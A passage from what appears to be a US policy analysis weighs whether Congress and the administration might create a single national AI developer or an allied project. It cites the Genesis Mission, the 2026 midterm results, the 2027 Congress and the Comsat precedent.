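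Some official statements favour a national effort. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, called for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 President Trump compared his Genesis Mission, which connects federal supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on them, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part in the mission while remaining competitors. Neither statement is for or against combining the labs, or an allied project that would supply models to other countries.

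A new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, in which groups supporting AI safety did well and the industry's campaign groups did poorly. Bills the present Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one meets, including the antitrust exemption unless the defence bill passes in time.

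Members of Congress who want more control over the AI companies may like public directors, price regulation and inspections, but many of them would probably distrust a law that gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet a monopoly. Kefauver objected to Comsat for a similar reason, and Congress took about seven months to pass Kennedy's bill even with the president's support. A law for a single AI developer would need a Democratic Congress and President Trump to agree on who controls the developer, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. The task force's deadline falls less than six weeks after the new Congress first meets, so the administration may settle on rules for separate labs before Congress seriously considers anything else.
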